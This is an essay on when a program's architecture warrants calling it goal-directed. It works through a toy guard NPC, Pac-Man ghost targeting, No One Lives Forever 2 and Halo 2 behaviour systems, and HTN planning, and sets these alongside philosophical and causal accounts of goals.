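# When a system's architecture warrants calling it goal-directed

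## What it would take to call a program goal-directed

Goal-directedness is the property of acting in order to bring about some outcome. People attribute it to each other, to animals and to machines, but philosophers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists give different accounts of when this is correct. The question has become practical as programs act with less supervision, because knowing a system's goal helps to predict what it will do in untested situations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. A program has an advantage over an animal here because someone built it out of parts, so we can ask which of those parts, if any, would justify saying that it has a goal.

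Suppose two guards in a shooting game each reload, open the door and shoot whenever the player runs into a certain room. Someone could watch fifty rounds without finding a difference between them. Then the player leans against the door from the inside. One guard keeps pushing at the door for as long as the player stays there. The other pushes once, turns away, climbs in through the window and shoots. Most players would say the second guard was after them, while the first was only running through a routine.

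That may be right, but the window doesn't prove it. A programmer could have given the second guard an extra instruction, "if the door does not open, use the window", in which case it too is following a routine, just a slightly longer one. Soldiers in the shooter *F.E.A.R.* really did go to a window when a door was held shut. Yet Orkin (2006), in *Three States and a Plan*, concedes that older techniques could have produced any single behaviour in the game, and says that the combination of them all became unmanageable.

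### A room, a guard and five actions

A non-player character, or NPC, is a game character that the program controls instead of a person. The guard below is a minimal NPC. It starts with an empty gun outside a room, and the player is inside. Five actions exist in its world.

| Action | Cost | What it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reload | 1 | guard outside | gun is loaded |
| Door | 1 | guard outside; fails if the player blocks the door | guard is inside |
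| Window | 3 | guard outside | guard is inside |
| Shoot | 1 | guard inside, gun loaded | target is dead |
| Punch | 4 | guard inside | target is dead |

The goal is TargetDead, a condition that is either true or false. Designers assign costs to actions to make some preferable to others, and these numbers need not represent time or effort. Four sequences reach the goal without unnecessary steps. Reload, Door, Shoot has the lowest total cost, at 3. Door, Punch costs 5, as does Reload, Window, Shoot. Window, Punch costs 7.

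The order of the guard's actions matters because it can reload only outside. Reload and Door have the same cost, so a guard that compared only the cost of its next action would have no basis for choosing between them. If it took the door first, it would face the player with an empty gun and could only punch. If it reloads first and then finds the door stuck, it can still finish with Window and Shoot, at a cost of 4.

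A policy is the complete mapping from what a system observes to what it does, however the system computes it. Arghal and colleagues write it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s, which leaves room for chance. The guard's best policy needs no chance, and while the target is alive it fits into five rules:

- Outside with an empty gun: Reload.
- Outside with a loaded gun, no sign that the door is stuck: Door.
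- Outside with a loaded gun, after the door has failed: Window.
- Inside with a loaded gun: Shoot.
- Inside with an empty gun: Punch.

These rules give the lowest-cost continuation in every situation that can arise in this world, but they do not include costs or TargetDead. A program that works out its moves from the table of actions can therefore have the same policy as one that looks them up in the list. As long as the world stays unchanged, watching the two programs act in it will never tell them apart.

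### Three kinds of controller

The oldest common way to run an NPC is a state machine, a controller with a fixed list of modes and hand-written rules for switching between them. The guard that kept pushing could have three modes, Reloading, Entering and Shooting. One rule moves it from Reloading to Entering once the gun is loaded, and another moves it to Shooting once it is inside. There is no other rule for leaving Entering, so a blocked door keeps the guard in that mode.

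A utility system scores each available action, then usually picks the one with the highest score or chooses at random, with higher scores more likely to be picked. Dill's *Dual-Utility Reasoning* contrasts this with the yes-or-no questions a typical state machine uses to choose what to do. A utility-based guard with a loaded gun might score Door at 0.8 and Window at 0.4. A failed push then lowers Door to 0.1, and the guard goes to the window. The designer decides where the scores come from. They may rest on a forecast of what each action will lead to, or only on the designer's feeling that guards look good in doorways.

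A planner works out a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a stated goal or task. In the toy world, it would take TargetDead, the guard's starting position and the table of actions, and return Reload, Door, Shoot. It typically searches by generating alternative sequences and comparing them before the guard moves. In *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games* (Orkin, 2003), a character follows its plan until the plan is complete, another goal becomes more relevant, or the plan stops being valid. If the plan fails, the character drops it and the planner makes a new one.

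According to *Social Impact*, a textbook section on AI in video games, early games typically used state machines, and *F.E.A.R.* (2005) was one of the first to plan successfully. *Tomb Raider* (2013) and *Middle-earth: Shadow of Mordor* (2014) later used similar planners. The two categories are not exclusive, since *F.E.A.R.* uses a planner to choose actions and a very small state machine to carry them out.

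### Five candidate features

Specialists who use "goal-directed" as a technical term don't all apply the same criteria. Orkin applies the term to the characters of *No One Lives Forever 2*, an earlier game from the same studio, because they keep switching to whichever goal is most relevant. Those characters had no planner; each goal came with its steps already written.

Researchers who study animal and human action are usually stricter. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, a neuroscience review, requires a goal-directed agent to display knowledge of what its actions cause and to select its behaviour using internal representations of the outcomes it desires. A later review, *Hierarchical Action Control*, gives a definition that an experimenter can check from outside. An action is goal-directed if it responds both to a change in its causal link to its consequences and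 to a change in the value of those consequences. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, apply the causal half of this idea to machine learning. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

Between them these definitions, together with the way planners work, suggest five features to look for in a program.

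1. A separate goal representation, meaning a part of the system that specifies an outcome and is distinct from the instructions for reaching it. The guard's program stores "TargetDead = true" in a slot of its own, with no steps attached.
2. An action model, the system's own record of what each action requires and what it changes. The guard's program holds the table above, including the fact that Reload works only outside.
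3. Choice by predicted outcome. The guard reloads first because the program has compared a sequence that kills the target for 3 with one that does so for 5.
4. Replanning, or working out a new course of action for the same goal after the old one fails. With the door stuck and the gun loaded, the program computes Window, Shoot.
5. Retargetability, the capacity to pursue a different outcome when only the goal representation changes. Put "guard is inside" in the slot and the guard walks through the door with its gun still empty, at a cost of 1.

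A planner of the simple sort described above has all five, but a program can have some of them without the others. A guard program could store TargetDead next to a fixed three-step routine that never reads it. The guard would then have something labelled a goal, but changing the label would not change its behavior. The utility guard that moved from the door to the window looked as if it had replanned, but it moved only because one score fell below another.

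We can just as easily make the opposite error and conclude that a system lacks a goal it actually has. If we delete Window from the planner's table and hold the door shut, the guard never gets in, although its goal and its method of choosing have not changed. Arghal and colleagues raise this as a general difficulty for judging goals by behaviour, since consistent failure may show that a system lacks ability rather than a goal.

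### Three answers about correctness

Someone could know every part of the guard and still not know what makes the sentence "this guard's goal is to kill the player" correct. Philosophers have offered at least three answers.

One answer is that a goal ascription is correct when it predicts the system's behaviour well. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) counts as a believer any system whose behaviour one can predict reliably and in bulk by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, a strategy it calls the intentional stance. A second answer is that a correct ascription names a state inside the system that produces the behaviour, which is close to the view that *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses as representationalism. A third is that a correct ascription reflects what designers made the system to do, or what selection favoured it for, in line with the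 notion of function in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004).

Each answer has complications. On Dennett's predictive view, belief is perfectly objective, though an observer can discern it only by adopting the predictive strategy and seeing how well it works. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this way of thinking rules out objective measurement, because any score shows only how well a chosen model fits the system. Appeals to function raise a separate complication for artifacts. The theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mostly concern what mental states are about, and they try to explain this without presupposing anyone's thoughts or intentions, but a game character's function comes directly from its makers' intentions.

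### Why use game characters

As *What is Game AI?* (Dill, 2013) describes it, game AI aims at the appearance of intelligence, and if a character behaves at all reasonably, players supply explanations for its decisions that are often much more complex than anything in the code. Such characters are useful for testing goal ascriptions because they invite mistakes, and for many of them the developers have published how the code works, so the mistakes can be identified.

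Dill tells a story about the original *Warcraft*, a strategy game, and reports having confirmed it with Bob Fitch, who led AI work on its publisher's strategy titles. The computer opponent waited for a fixed time and then began creating units just beyond the area the player could see. It sent wave after wave until the player's defences were close to collapse, then stopped, which let the player defeat the remaining units and win. The program had no aim of winning, and its designers wanted the player to win narrowly. Even so, the player would have taken it for an enemy doing its best to win, and for most of the battle that assumption would have predicted the attacks well enough.

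Professional observers are fooled too. In *Kohan 2*, another strategy game, Dill's team gave the computer side a random chance, about every thirty seconds, to explore a place where the program had already recorded something good. They also gave it rough figures for enemy strength in areas it had not scouted. No reviewer noticed either cheat, and many of the clever behaviours they credited to the AI were side effects of the cheating.

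A trained neural network usually comes with no such account, because training sets its internal numbers, or weights, and nobody writes the goal down. Recovering the goal can be hard even for tiny networks. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that goals are not directly encoded in a network, though they allow that the kind of classifier they used may be at fault, and raw weights are only one place to look.

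If a test indicates that the guard with the window has a separate goal representation, someone can check that result by reading the program or its developer's description. Developers' talks and book chapters simplify and rarely include the full code, but they usually give enough detail to show whether a character's goal is separate from its instructions and whether the program compares alternatives before the character moves.

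## Guards run by state machines

The toy guard that kept pushing at the door runs on three modes. Each mode has one action and one rule for leaving it.

| Mode | Action | Rule for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Reloading | Reload | once the gun is loaded, go to Entering |
| Entering | Door | once the guard is inside, go to Shooting |
| Shooting | Shoot | once the target is dead, stop |

When the door is free, the guard reloads, walks in and shoots, which happens to be the most efficient sequence in the toy world. If the door is blocked, the guard stays in the Entering state. TargetDead appears in the bottom row, but only as a stopping condition. If a designer replaced it with "guard is inside", the guard would still load its gun before going in, because nothing connects the stopping condition to the earlier steps.

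A designer who notices the stuck guard can fix it in a few minutes by adding a fourth mode, Climbing, whose action is Window. One new rule sends the guard from Entering to Climbing when the door fails, and another sends it from Climbing to Shooting once it is inside. The guard now reloads, pushes the door once, climbs in and shoots.

Then someone lets the player bar the window too, and the guard gets stuck in Climbing. The designer adds a rule that sends it back to the door when the window fails. The guard now goes back and forth between door and window until the player leaves one open, and it looks determined. Next, a level designer places the guard inside the room with an empty gun. Reload works only outside, so the guard stays in Reloading while the player shoots it. A punch would have worked, but no mode includes one. Each patch covers one disturbance that somebody anticipated or saw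 in testing.

Orkin describes the same burden in commercial games. Developers can put the switching logic in the program code, a table, a script or a visual editor, but someone has to specify it by hand. Late in the development of *No One Lives Forever 2*, his team decided that characters should turn on the lights when they entered a dark room, and the programmers had to go back through one state machine after another to add this.

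### How a Pac-Man ghost chooses its way

Some state machines rely more on a general rule. The four ghosts in the 1980 arcade game *Pac-Man* are a well-documented case, because Pittman (2015), in *The Pac-Man Dossier*, checked an account of their movements against the game's original code.

The ghosts in Pac-Man have three modes. In chase mode, most of them go after Pac-Man. In scatter mode, they head for the corners of the maze. In frightened mode, which begins when Pac-Man eats one of four large dots, they turn more or less at random. A timer switches between chase and scatter. On level 1, the ghosts scatter for 7 seconds and chase for 20, repeat this once, scatter for 5, chase for 20, scatter for 5 more, and then chase for good.

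In both chase and scatter modes, the program gives each ghost a target tile on the 28-by-36 grid that covers the screen. The modes differ only in where that tile is. When a ghost is one tile away from a junction, the program compares the exits, excluding the way the ghost came. It measures the straight-line distance from the tile just beyond each exit to the target and picks the exit with the shortest distance. It breaks ties in the order up, left, down, right.

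Suppose a ghost is moving up towards a four-way junction at column 10, row 20, with rows counted from the top of the screen. It can go up, left or right. The table gives the distances for two possible targets.

| Exit | Tile beyond the junction | Distance to target (16, 18) | Distance to target (4, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | (10, 19) | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Left | (9, 20) | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| Right | (11, 20) | 5.4 | 7.0 |

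The ghost turns right for the target at (16, 18) and left for the one at (4, 20).

The rule doesn't account for walls further on. For example, a ghost might reach a T-junction at (10, 10), where it can go only left or right, while Pac-Man stands still at (8, 6). The ghost goes left because, in a straight line, the tile on the left is 4.1 tiles from Pac-Man and the tile on the right is 5. But the left corridor runs to column 2 before it turns up to row 6 and comes back, so the ghost travels 18 tiles to reach Pac-Man. The right corridor turns up at column 11 and would get it there in 8.

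The real maze has a tunnel joining its left and right edges. Pittman, posting on a forum as jpittman (2009), explained that the ghosts have no concept of the tunnel and take the best turn at each junction. A ghost at the left edge with a target at the right edge will therefore usually turn back into the maze, even when the tunnel would be shorter.

A Pac-Man ghost has a modest goal representation. Two stored numbers specify a place, and the steering rule works for any place. The program can also change the target. After Pac-Man eats a ghost, its eyes travel back to the pen in the middle of the maze because their new target is just above the pen's door. The program checks where each exit would put the ghost one tile later, which is a very short forecast, but it never compares routes. A program can evidently have a separate, changeable goal without planning.

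A ghost's goal is only to reach its target tile, though most players would say it is to catch Pac-Man. Blinky, the red ghost, targets Pac-Man's own tile, and Pinky targets the tile four ahead of Pac-Man. When Pac-Man comes straight at Pinky from close by, the target lands behind Pinky, which then turns off at the next junction if it can and misses an easy catch. Good players head straight at Pinky on purpose to cause this. The player loses a life because a separate part of the program checks whether Pac-Man and a ghost occupy the same tile.

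### Purpose as correction

Researchers in an older tradition would say the ghost has a purpose without looking at its code. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, such as reaching another object. They add that all such behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the system according to how far off it is. On this account, a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose of its own, but a clock does not, even though its maker had one, because its hands are not moving towards any final condition.

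Blinky does well by this standard. The target moves whenever Pac-Man does, and Blinky's next turn reduces the new distance as far as the rule allows. Rosenblueth and colleagues also distinguish an amoeba, which only follows a source, from a cat, which runs to where the mouse is going to be. Blinky is like the amoeba. Pinky looks more like the cat because it aims four tiles ahead of Pac-Man, but the program applies that fixed offset whether or not Pac-Man is about to turn a corner.

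Later philosophers tried to make the criterion more exact. Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* takes the concept of plasticity from R. B. Braithwaite's 1947 work, and Ernest Nagel paired plasticity with persistence. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) explains Nagel's terms: a plastic system can reach its goal by different paths and from different starting points, and a persistent system adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it. Nagel's example is the water content of human blood. If it rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, until the level is back near 90%.

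The three-mode guard meets neither criterion when someone holds the door shut. It pushes for as long as it has to but never adjusts, so it is persistent only in the everyday sense. The guard that alternates between door and window does better, with only two or three extra rules. Blinky easily meets both criteria because it can start from almost anywhere, take many routes and recover when Pac-Man changes direction.

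Behaviour is a poorer guide to what the goal is. In scatter mode, all four target tiles lie outside the maze walls, where no ghost can go, so each ghost circles near its corner until the mode changes. An observer would probably say that it was patrolling. Clyde, the orange ghost, is even harder to interpret. Its target is Pac-Man when the two are at least eight tiles apart and its own corner when they are closer. If Pac-Man stands still in the right place, Clyde moves in circles and appears to be keeping its distance, although the program contains no such goal.

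A thermostat also passes the feedback criterion. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, describes one that keeps a room near 68 degrees by closing its switch at 66 and opening it at 70. He argues that this simple mechanism explains everything the thermostat does without reference to 68 degrees as a goal, and that the goal-based account is therefore false. Tugby, however, counts a thermostat as arguably goal-directed in *Teleology*.

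Bennett's argument also applies to the ghost to some extent, since a few lines of arithmetic cover all its turns. The arithmetic uses a stored target, and one can't predict the ghost's next turn without knowing it. But adding a dial to the thermostat gives it a stored setting too, and most people wouldn't think the dial had changed much.

A marble at the bottom of a bowl is a worse problem for the feedback tradition. Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the marble is plastic, because it can return to the bottom from any side, and persistent, because it does so whenever something knocks it away. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that independent variables govern the system. Bedau replies with slightly more complicated pendulums. If a steel bob hangs over a magnet, for example, two independent forces bring it back to rest, yet adding the magnet surely hasn't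 given the pendulum a goal.

Nagel's last repair was to require that the arrangement of the system's parts produce the balance between what disturbs the system and what restores it. Removing the governor from a steam engine, for example, leaves nothing to correct the engine's speed. Bedau answers that smashing a bowl likewise leaves nothing to return a marble to the bottom. He concludes that the fault lies in trying to define goals without reference to value. One could also conclude that a record of successful corrections, however long, doesn't show how the system produces them.

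The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed because an internal program guides it, and that feedback only makes it more precise. Nagel objected that nobody can observe such a program, and for that reason he kept to a behavioural account. Okasha finds the objection unconvincing, because how we can tell that something has a goal is a separate question from what having a goal consists in. The objection is even weaker for a game character, whose program somebody can usually read.

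### Changing what an action does

The adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues uses experiments to try to improve on feedback as a criterion. They begin with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would have been the same size even if the pipe were wider, whereas an agent, in their sense, would have adapted if it knew about the change.

"Discovering Agents" pairs every ordinary variable in a model with a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on the others. Its simplest example is a mouse on three squares in a row. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. Because of ice, it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether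 it gets the cheese. The mechanism variables are the mouse's rule for choosing, the 0.75 probability of reaching the chosen side and the 0.9 probability that the cheese is on the right.

If the cheese is worth 1, going right has an expected value of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left has an expected value of 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. If the experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, the two values swap. A mouse that is trying to get the cheese and knows about the change will start going left. The same happens if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

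The experimenter has to change p, the chance that the mouse ends up where it chose, or q, the chance that the cheese is on the right, enough to make a different choice best. The advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 at the original values. Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces it to 0.10, but right is still the better choice, so a mouse that keeps going right gives no evidence either way.

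The condition that the mouse is aware of the change matters just as much. The mouse could learn of the change if the experimenter keeps the cheese mostly on the left over many trials. If the experimenter moves the cheese in a single trial and the mouse can't notice, it will go right as usual, and this is no evidence that it wasn't after the cheese.

Further experiments can distinguish the mouse's goal from the means it uses to reach that goal. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, the mouse should stop adapting to changes in the ice, which would show that its position mattered only as a means. The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the model leaves out the cheese, the method will label the mouse's position as what the mouse values.

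Kenton and colleagues imagine someone replacing a thermostat's heater with a device that cools. When the room falls to 66 degrees, the switch closes as before and the room gets even colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so on its own it isn't an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues think much of the goal-directedness of simple agents comes from the process that creates them. They say the same of most systems trained by trial and error, because the training process can adapt but the finished policy generally can't once training has stopped.

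Blinky, taken alone, fails the adaptation test in the same way. Suppose a wiring fault makes every ghost that turns left go right, and vice versa. The program will keep measuring the tile on the left and turning "left" towards it, and the ghost will move away from Pac-Man. Blinky's turns in response to Pac-Man's movements don't count as adaptation, because the test requires the policy itself to change and a single fixed policy already covers every position Pac-Man can take.

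The patched guard also doesn't adapt to what its actions do. If the level designer bricks up the door for good, the guard will still push it once in every round before going to the window. If it did adapt, and had some way of finding out about the bricks, it would go straight to the window.

### Whose goal is it?

The ghost and the guard also count as agents if their makers are included in the system. A developer who saw the ghosts running away from Pac-Man would have changed the code. But a clockmaker would also have fixed a clock whose hands ran backwards, so a clock and its maker together count as an agent too. Judging artifacts together with their makers is therefore a poor way to tell one artifact from another, and it raises the question of whether the goal was ever the artifact's own.

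There is a good case for saying that a program's goal comes from its makers. When a tester reports the guard at the blocked door as a bug, the report makes sense only if the guard was supposed to get in. *Function and Teleology*, a chapter in a companion to the philosophy of biology, says that ascribing a function to a thing sets a norm for what it is supposed to do. In *Pac-Man*, for example, an arithmetic error affects the ghost Pinky. When Pac-Man faces up, the error puts Pinky's target four tiles up and also four tiles to the left. With Pac-Man at (14, 20), the target should be (14, 16) but comes out as (10, 16). Pinky behaves perfectly if judged only by its stored target, so we need to refer to the programmers' intention to call this a mistake.

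Natural selection could give animals goals, as a programmer gives Pinky one. *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (Ayala, 1970) describes natural selection as a mechanistic process that accounts for end-directed structures in living things, so a goal can come from a history in which nobody intended anything.

The difficulty is that designers often want a character to do something other than what it appears to be trying to do. According to Pittman, the designers of *Pac-Man* had the ghosts attack in waves so that the assault would not be endless, and the scatter periods give the player time to clear dangerous parts of the maze. If a ghost's goal is whatever its designers wanted from it, then its goal includes letting the player get away.

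Selection produces similar mismatches. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down in the water over the day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them constant, because the plankton respond to artificial lights, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but agrees that a behaviour's goal and function can differ in this way. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, instead locate norms in the organisation of the system's own activity. On their account, failure is a lack of coordination among the system's goals and ways of acting.

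The makers' purpose seems to be the wrong basis for deciding whether a program's architecture warrants calling it goal-directed. That purpose explains why the guard has its rules and why getting stuck counts as a failure, but it doesn't help the guard get through the door. Pac-Man's developers could adapt the ghosts only while they were still working on them. Once the machine was in an arcade, anyone who wanted to know which way Pinky would turn needed the target that the faulty code produced.

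## Named goals and tasks: No One Lives Forever 2, Halo 2 and task-network planners

Designers can also express their purposes in the names they give a program's parts. In the spy shooter *No One Lives Forever 2* (2002), a character typically had about 25 components that the programmers called goals in the code, including Sleep, Patrol, Investigate and Chase.

A diagram by Orkin shows three of these goals with their priorities: Work has 8, Stunned has 80 and Death has 100. Death is the component that takes over once somebody has killed the character, and its high priority stops the character from going back to work. Taken literally, the names would wrongly imply that the character wants to die more than it wants anything else.

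### Goals with the steps built in

Each goal in *No One Lives Forever 2* included a calculation of its current relevance and a test for whether it was complete. The character followed a state machine stored inside the active goal. Orkin calls this state machine an embedded plan, and it could branch only where its author had put a branch.

When the player shot a character working at a desk, the developers wanted the character to slump over it. Instead he finished his work, stood up, pushed in his chair and fell to the floor. The Death goal had a higher priority than the Work goal (100 versus 8), but only the Work goal recorded that he was sitting. Because the goals shared no information, each had to return the character to a default posture before another could start.

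Adding states to the Work goal could have fixed this case, as Wardrip-Fruin (2008) notes in *Beyond Compartmentalized Actions*. But the developers had divided behaviour into separate goals to keep each state machine small, and adding states for every such case would have made the state machines complex again.

The programmers still had to add many patches. Some policemen in the game were out of shape and stopped every few seconds during a chase to catch their breath. Only these policemen did this, but the programmers had to put a check for it in the Chase goal's state machine. The late request for characters to turn on the lights was harder to handle, because the program had no single record of what walking into a room required. The programmers had the same trouble when they decided that characters should use security keypads before opening doors.

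### McDermott's warning

The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized labels like these in a 1976 article, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Paine (2009) explains in a summary with the same title that McDermott objected to programmers naming a component after what they would like it to do. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics", and GOAL is one of the examples in the passage that Mitchell (2021) quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. McDermott advised researchers who have named a program's main loop UNDERSTAND to rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still believes that it understands something.

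If we rename the Work goal G0034, it still has a relevance calculation, a completion test and a state machine that sits a character down at a desk and later stands him up again. Someone reading the code could work out that the component produces office scenes, but would find no sign that the program chose these steps because of what they lead to, since a programmer chose them.

The renaming exercise can also show that a component deserves its name. McDermott presumes that the researcher is begging the question, but allows for proof otherwise. A Pac-Man ghost's target tile, for example, is just two numbers, but the ghost moves toward it whatever the programmers call it.

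Mitchell finds the same habit in more recent talk about AI. One of her examples is DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis's remark that the goal of AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program, was to beat the best human players. She allows that this may be shorthand, but thinks it can mislead the public and even shape how experts think about their own systems.

The games industry uses "goal-directed" more loosely than McDermott would have liked. In his 2003 article, Orkin writes that a goal-directed character decides autonomously to activate whichever behaviour will satisfy its most relevant goal. This definition is useful to developers because it separates characters that choose among many small routines from those that run on one enormous state machine. The programmers of *No One Lives Forever 2* could write the rules for choosing between routines separately from the routines.

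The definition assumes that the chosen behaviour will satisfy the goal. In *No One Lives Forever 2*, whoever wrote each routine had to ensure this in advance. If one of the unfit policemen chased the player along a moving walkway that carried him backwards as fast as he could run, he would keep running, with pauses for breath, unless somebody had written a branch for moving walkways. He meets the industry's definition but fails the stricter one from *Hierarchical Action Control*, which requires an action to respond to changes in its effects.

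### How a character in Halo 2 picks its behaviour

A behaviour tree arranges a character's possible behaviours in branches. The behaviours at the tips perform actions such as shooting or throwing a grenade, and those higher up choose among the ones below them. *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI* (Isla, 2005) describes an influential example from the shooter *Halo 2*, whose core tree had around 50 behaviours with names such as engage, search and self-preservation.

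Isla considered having each behaviour calculate a relevance score and choosing the one with the highest score. He judged that this works for two or three options, but that with twenty or more it becomes almost impossible to adjust the numbers to get a specific set of priorities. *Halo 2* mostly uses ordered lists with yes-or-no tests instead.

1. The program starts at the top of the tree and takes the first list of options.
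2. It skips any option whose tags don't match the character's situation. The tags cover common conditions, such as whether the character is driving, riding as a passenger or on foot, and whether it can see a target.
3. It goes down the remaining options in order of priority and runs each one's relevance test. The first to pass wins.
4. If the winner has options of its own, the program repeats the process there until it reaches a behaviour that does something.
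5. At the next update, it checks again. An option higher on the list can interrupt the one that is running.

Sometimes the order of priority has to change. A character should normally fight before it gets into a nearby vehicle, but if the player is already in the vehicle, the character should get in first. Isla's team handled this with an impulse, a separate entry that has its own test and points to a behaviour elsewhere in the tree. The list becomes "player in vehicle", then "fight", then "enter vehicle", and the first entry points to the third. A soldier who leaves a gunfight to join the player looks loyal, but he does it because of this added entry.

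The designers wanted players to read the characters this way. Isla imagines a player who thinks that a grunt, one of the game's cowardly aliens, fled from an energy sword because it was scared and then fought back because it was cornered. Grunts have unusually many retreat impulses. One enters the tree for a second or two after a leader dies, and can make a grunt flee only if nothing of higher priority is relevant.

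*Halo 2* also stores what each character has perceived about possible targets, including where it last saw them. This record can be wrong, so if the player slips away unseen, a character may keep acting as if the player were still behind the same rock. The program also records when a search for a target fails, so the character can give up on that target and still search for others.

That makes the characters better informed than a Pac-Man ghost, and a stored position that can be wrong might interest philosophers who look for beliefs inside a system. But Isla calls this model of the world extremely rudimentary. It is a flat list of potential targets that leaves out weapons, machines and lifts, and it doesn't represent what the character's own actions would change. The program comes closest to forecasting when it chooses where a character should shoot from. It searches the spots a designer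 has marked for one with a clear line to the target's stored position.

### Behaviour trees and state machines

Isla describes the *Halo 2* design as a hierarchical state machine or a behaviour tree, as if the choice of term hardly mattered. Later work shows when the two are equivalent, and the toy guard makes the difference easy to see. Here is its policy as a prioritised list, which the program checks from the top at every update while the target is alive:

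1. If inside with a loaded gun, Shoot.
2. If inside, Punch.
3. If the gun is empty, Reload.
4. If there is no note that the door is stuck, Door.
5. Otherwise, Window.

When this guard is put in the room with an empty gun, it punches immediately, whereas the three-mode guard stayed in Reloading until the player shot it. *Halo 2*'s lists work in the same way. According to *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2024), an action in a behaviour tree can report that it is still running, which lets the program re-evaluate the whole tree and switch to something more urgent.

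The fourth line has to depend on a note because, after a failed push, a guard outside with a loaded gun observes exactly what it observed before. If the program chose only by current observations, the guard would return to the door.

Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, make this precise. They represent any controller as a function f that takes the whole sequence of inputs so far, x₀ to xₙ, and returns an action. A controller is reactive, in their terminology, if some simpler function r gives the same answer from the latest input alone:

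f(x₀, …, xₙ) = r(xₙ)

A behaviour tree without stored variables is reactive, whereas a state machine's current mode can depend on earlier inputs. Biggar and colleagues show that such a tree therefore cannot in general reproduce a state machine using only the same actions and conditions. If the tree can read and write stored variables, the two are equally expressive, but the tree becomes harder to read because the reader must keep track of the variables as well as the branches.

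Most behaviour trees in use do have such a memory, including those in the Unreal Engine, which many games use. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (Serbinowska, Karsai and colleagues, 2024) shows how to turn these trees into state machines, provided that the memory and the possible inputs are finite. The state machine has one state for every combination of the active node, the status of every node and the contents of memory. A tree with five nodes, four possible statuses per node and one yes-or-no value in memory gives 5 × 4⁵ × 2 = 10,240 combinations, most of which will never occur. If the memory can hold integers of any size, the tree has the computing power of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

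Software can now convert behavior trees into state machines and check the results. In *Towards An LLM-Driven Unified Conversion Framework for BT and FSM* (2026), three conversion methods produced state machines that a verification program showed to be equivalent to the original tree. A fourth left out expected paths and added redundant transitions.

The behavior tree of a soldier in *Halo 2* has a self-preservation branch, but an equivalent state machine with thousands of numbered states would produce the same behavior. If the branch is enough to give the soldier the goal of surviving, then a soldier running on the state machine has that goal too. The tree is much easier for a programmer to read and edit, but its layout doesn't add a description of the outcome to be reached or of the effects of actions.

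### Planning by breaking down tasks

A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner can have that record. It starts from a task and breaks it into smaller tasks until only basic actions remain. *HTN Planning Notes*, from a course at the University of Edinburgh, describes the method as planning to perform tasks rather than to achieve goals. *HTN Representation and Planning* (Nau, 2025) explains that it suits problems where people already have ideas about how to look for a solution, such as planning a trip to a distant city, where a brute-force search would have to consider many combinations of vehicles and routes.

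*Killzone 2* (2009) was the first commercial video game built with this approach, according to *Social Impact*. *Hierarchical Task Network Plan Reuse* lists *Killzone 3* and *Transformers: Fall of Cybertron* as later examples.

The designer writes methods, which specify how to break a compound task into subtasks. A method can have several branches, each with conditions. The planner takes the first branch whose conditions hold and works through its subtasks in order. If it can't plan one of them, it backtracks and tries the next branch. The toy guard needs only two compound tasks.

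| Compound task | Condition | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | gun is loaded | GetInside, Shoot |
| Attack | guard is outside | Reload, GetInside, Shoot |
| Attack | none | GetInside, Punch |
| GetInside | guard is inside | nothing to do |
| GetInside | no note that the door is stuck | Door |
| GetInside | none | Window |

The planner also has the original table of what each action needs and what it changes. The guard starts outside with an empty gun, and the planner receives the task Attack. The first branch fails because the gun is empty. The second applies, so the planner adds Reload to the plan and marks the gun as loaded in a simulated copy of the world. It then breaks GetInside down into Door and marks the guard as inside. Shoot needs a loaded gun and a guard inside, and both are now true in the simulated copy. The planner returns Reload, Door, Shoot before the guard has moved. If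 the door sticks when the guard tries it, the planner starts again from the new situation and returns Window, Shoot.

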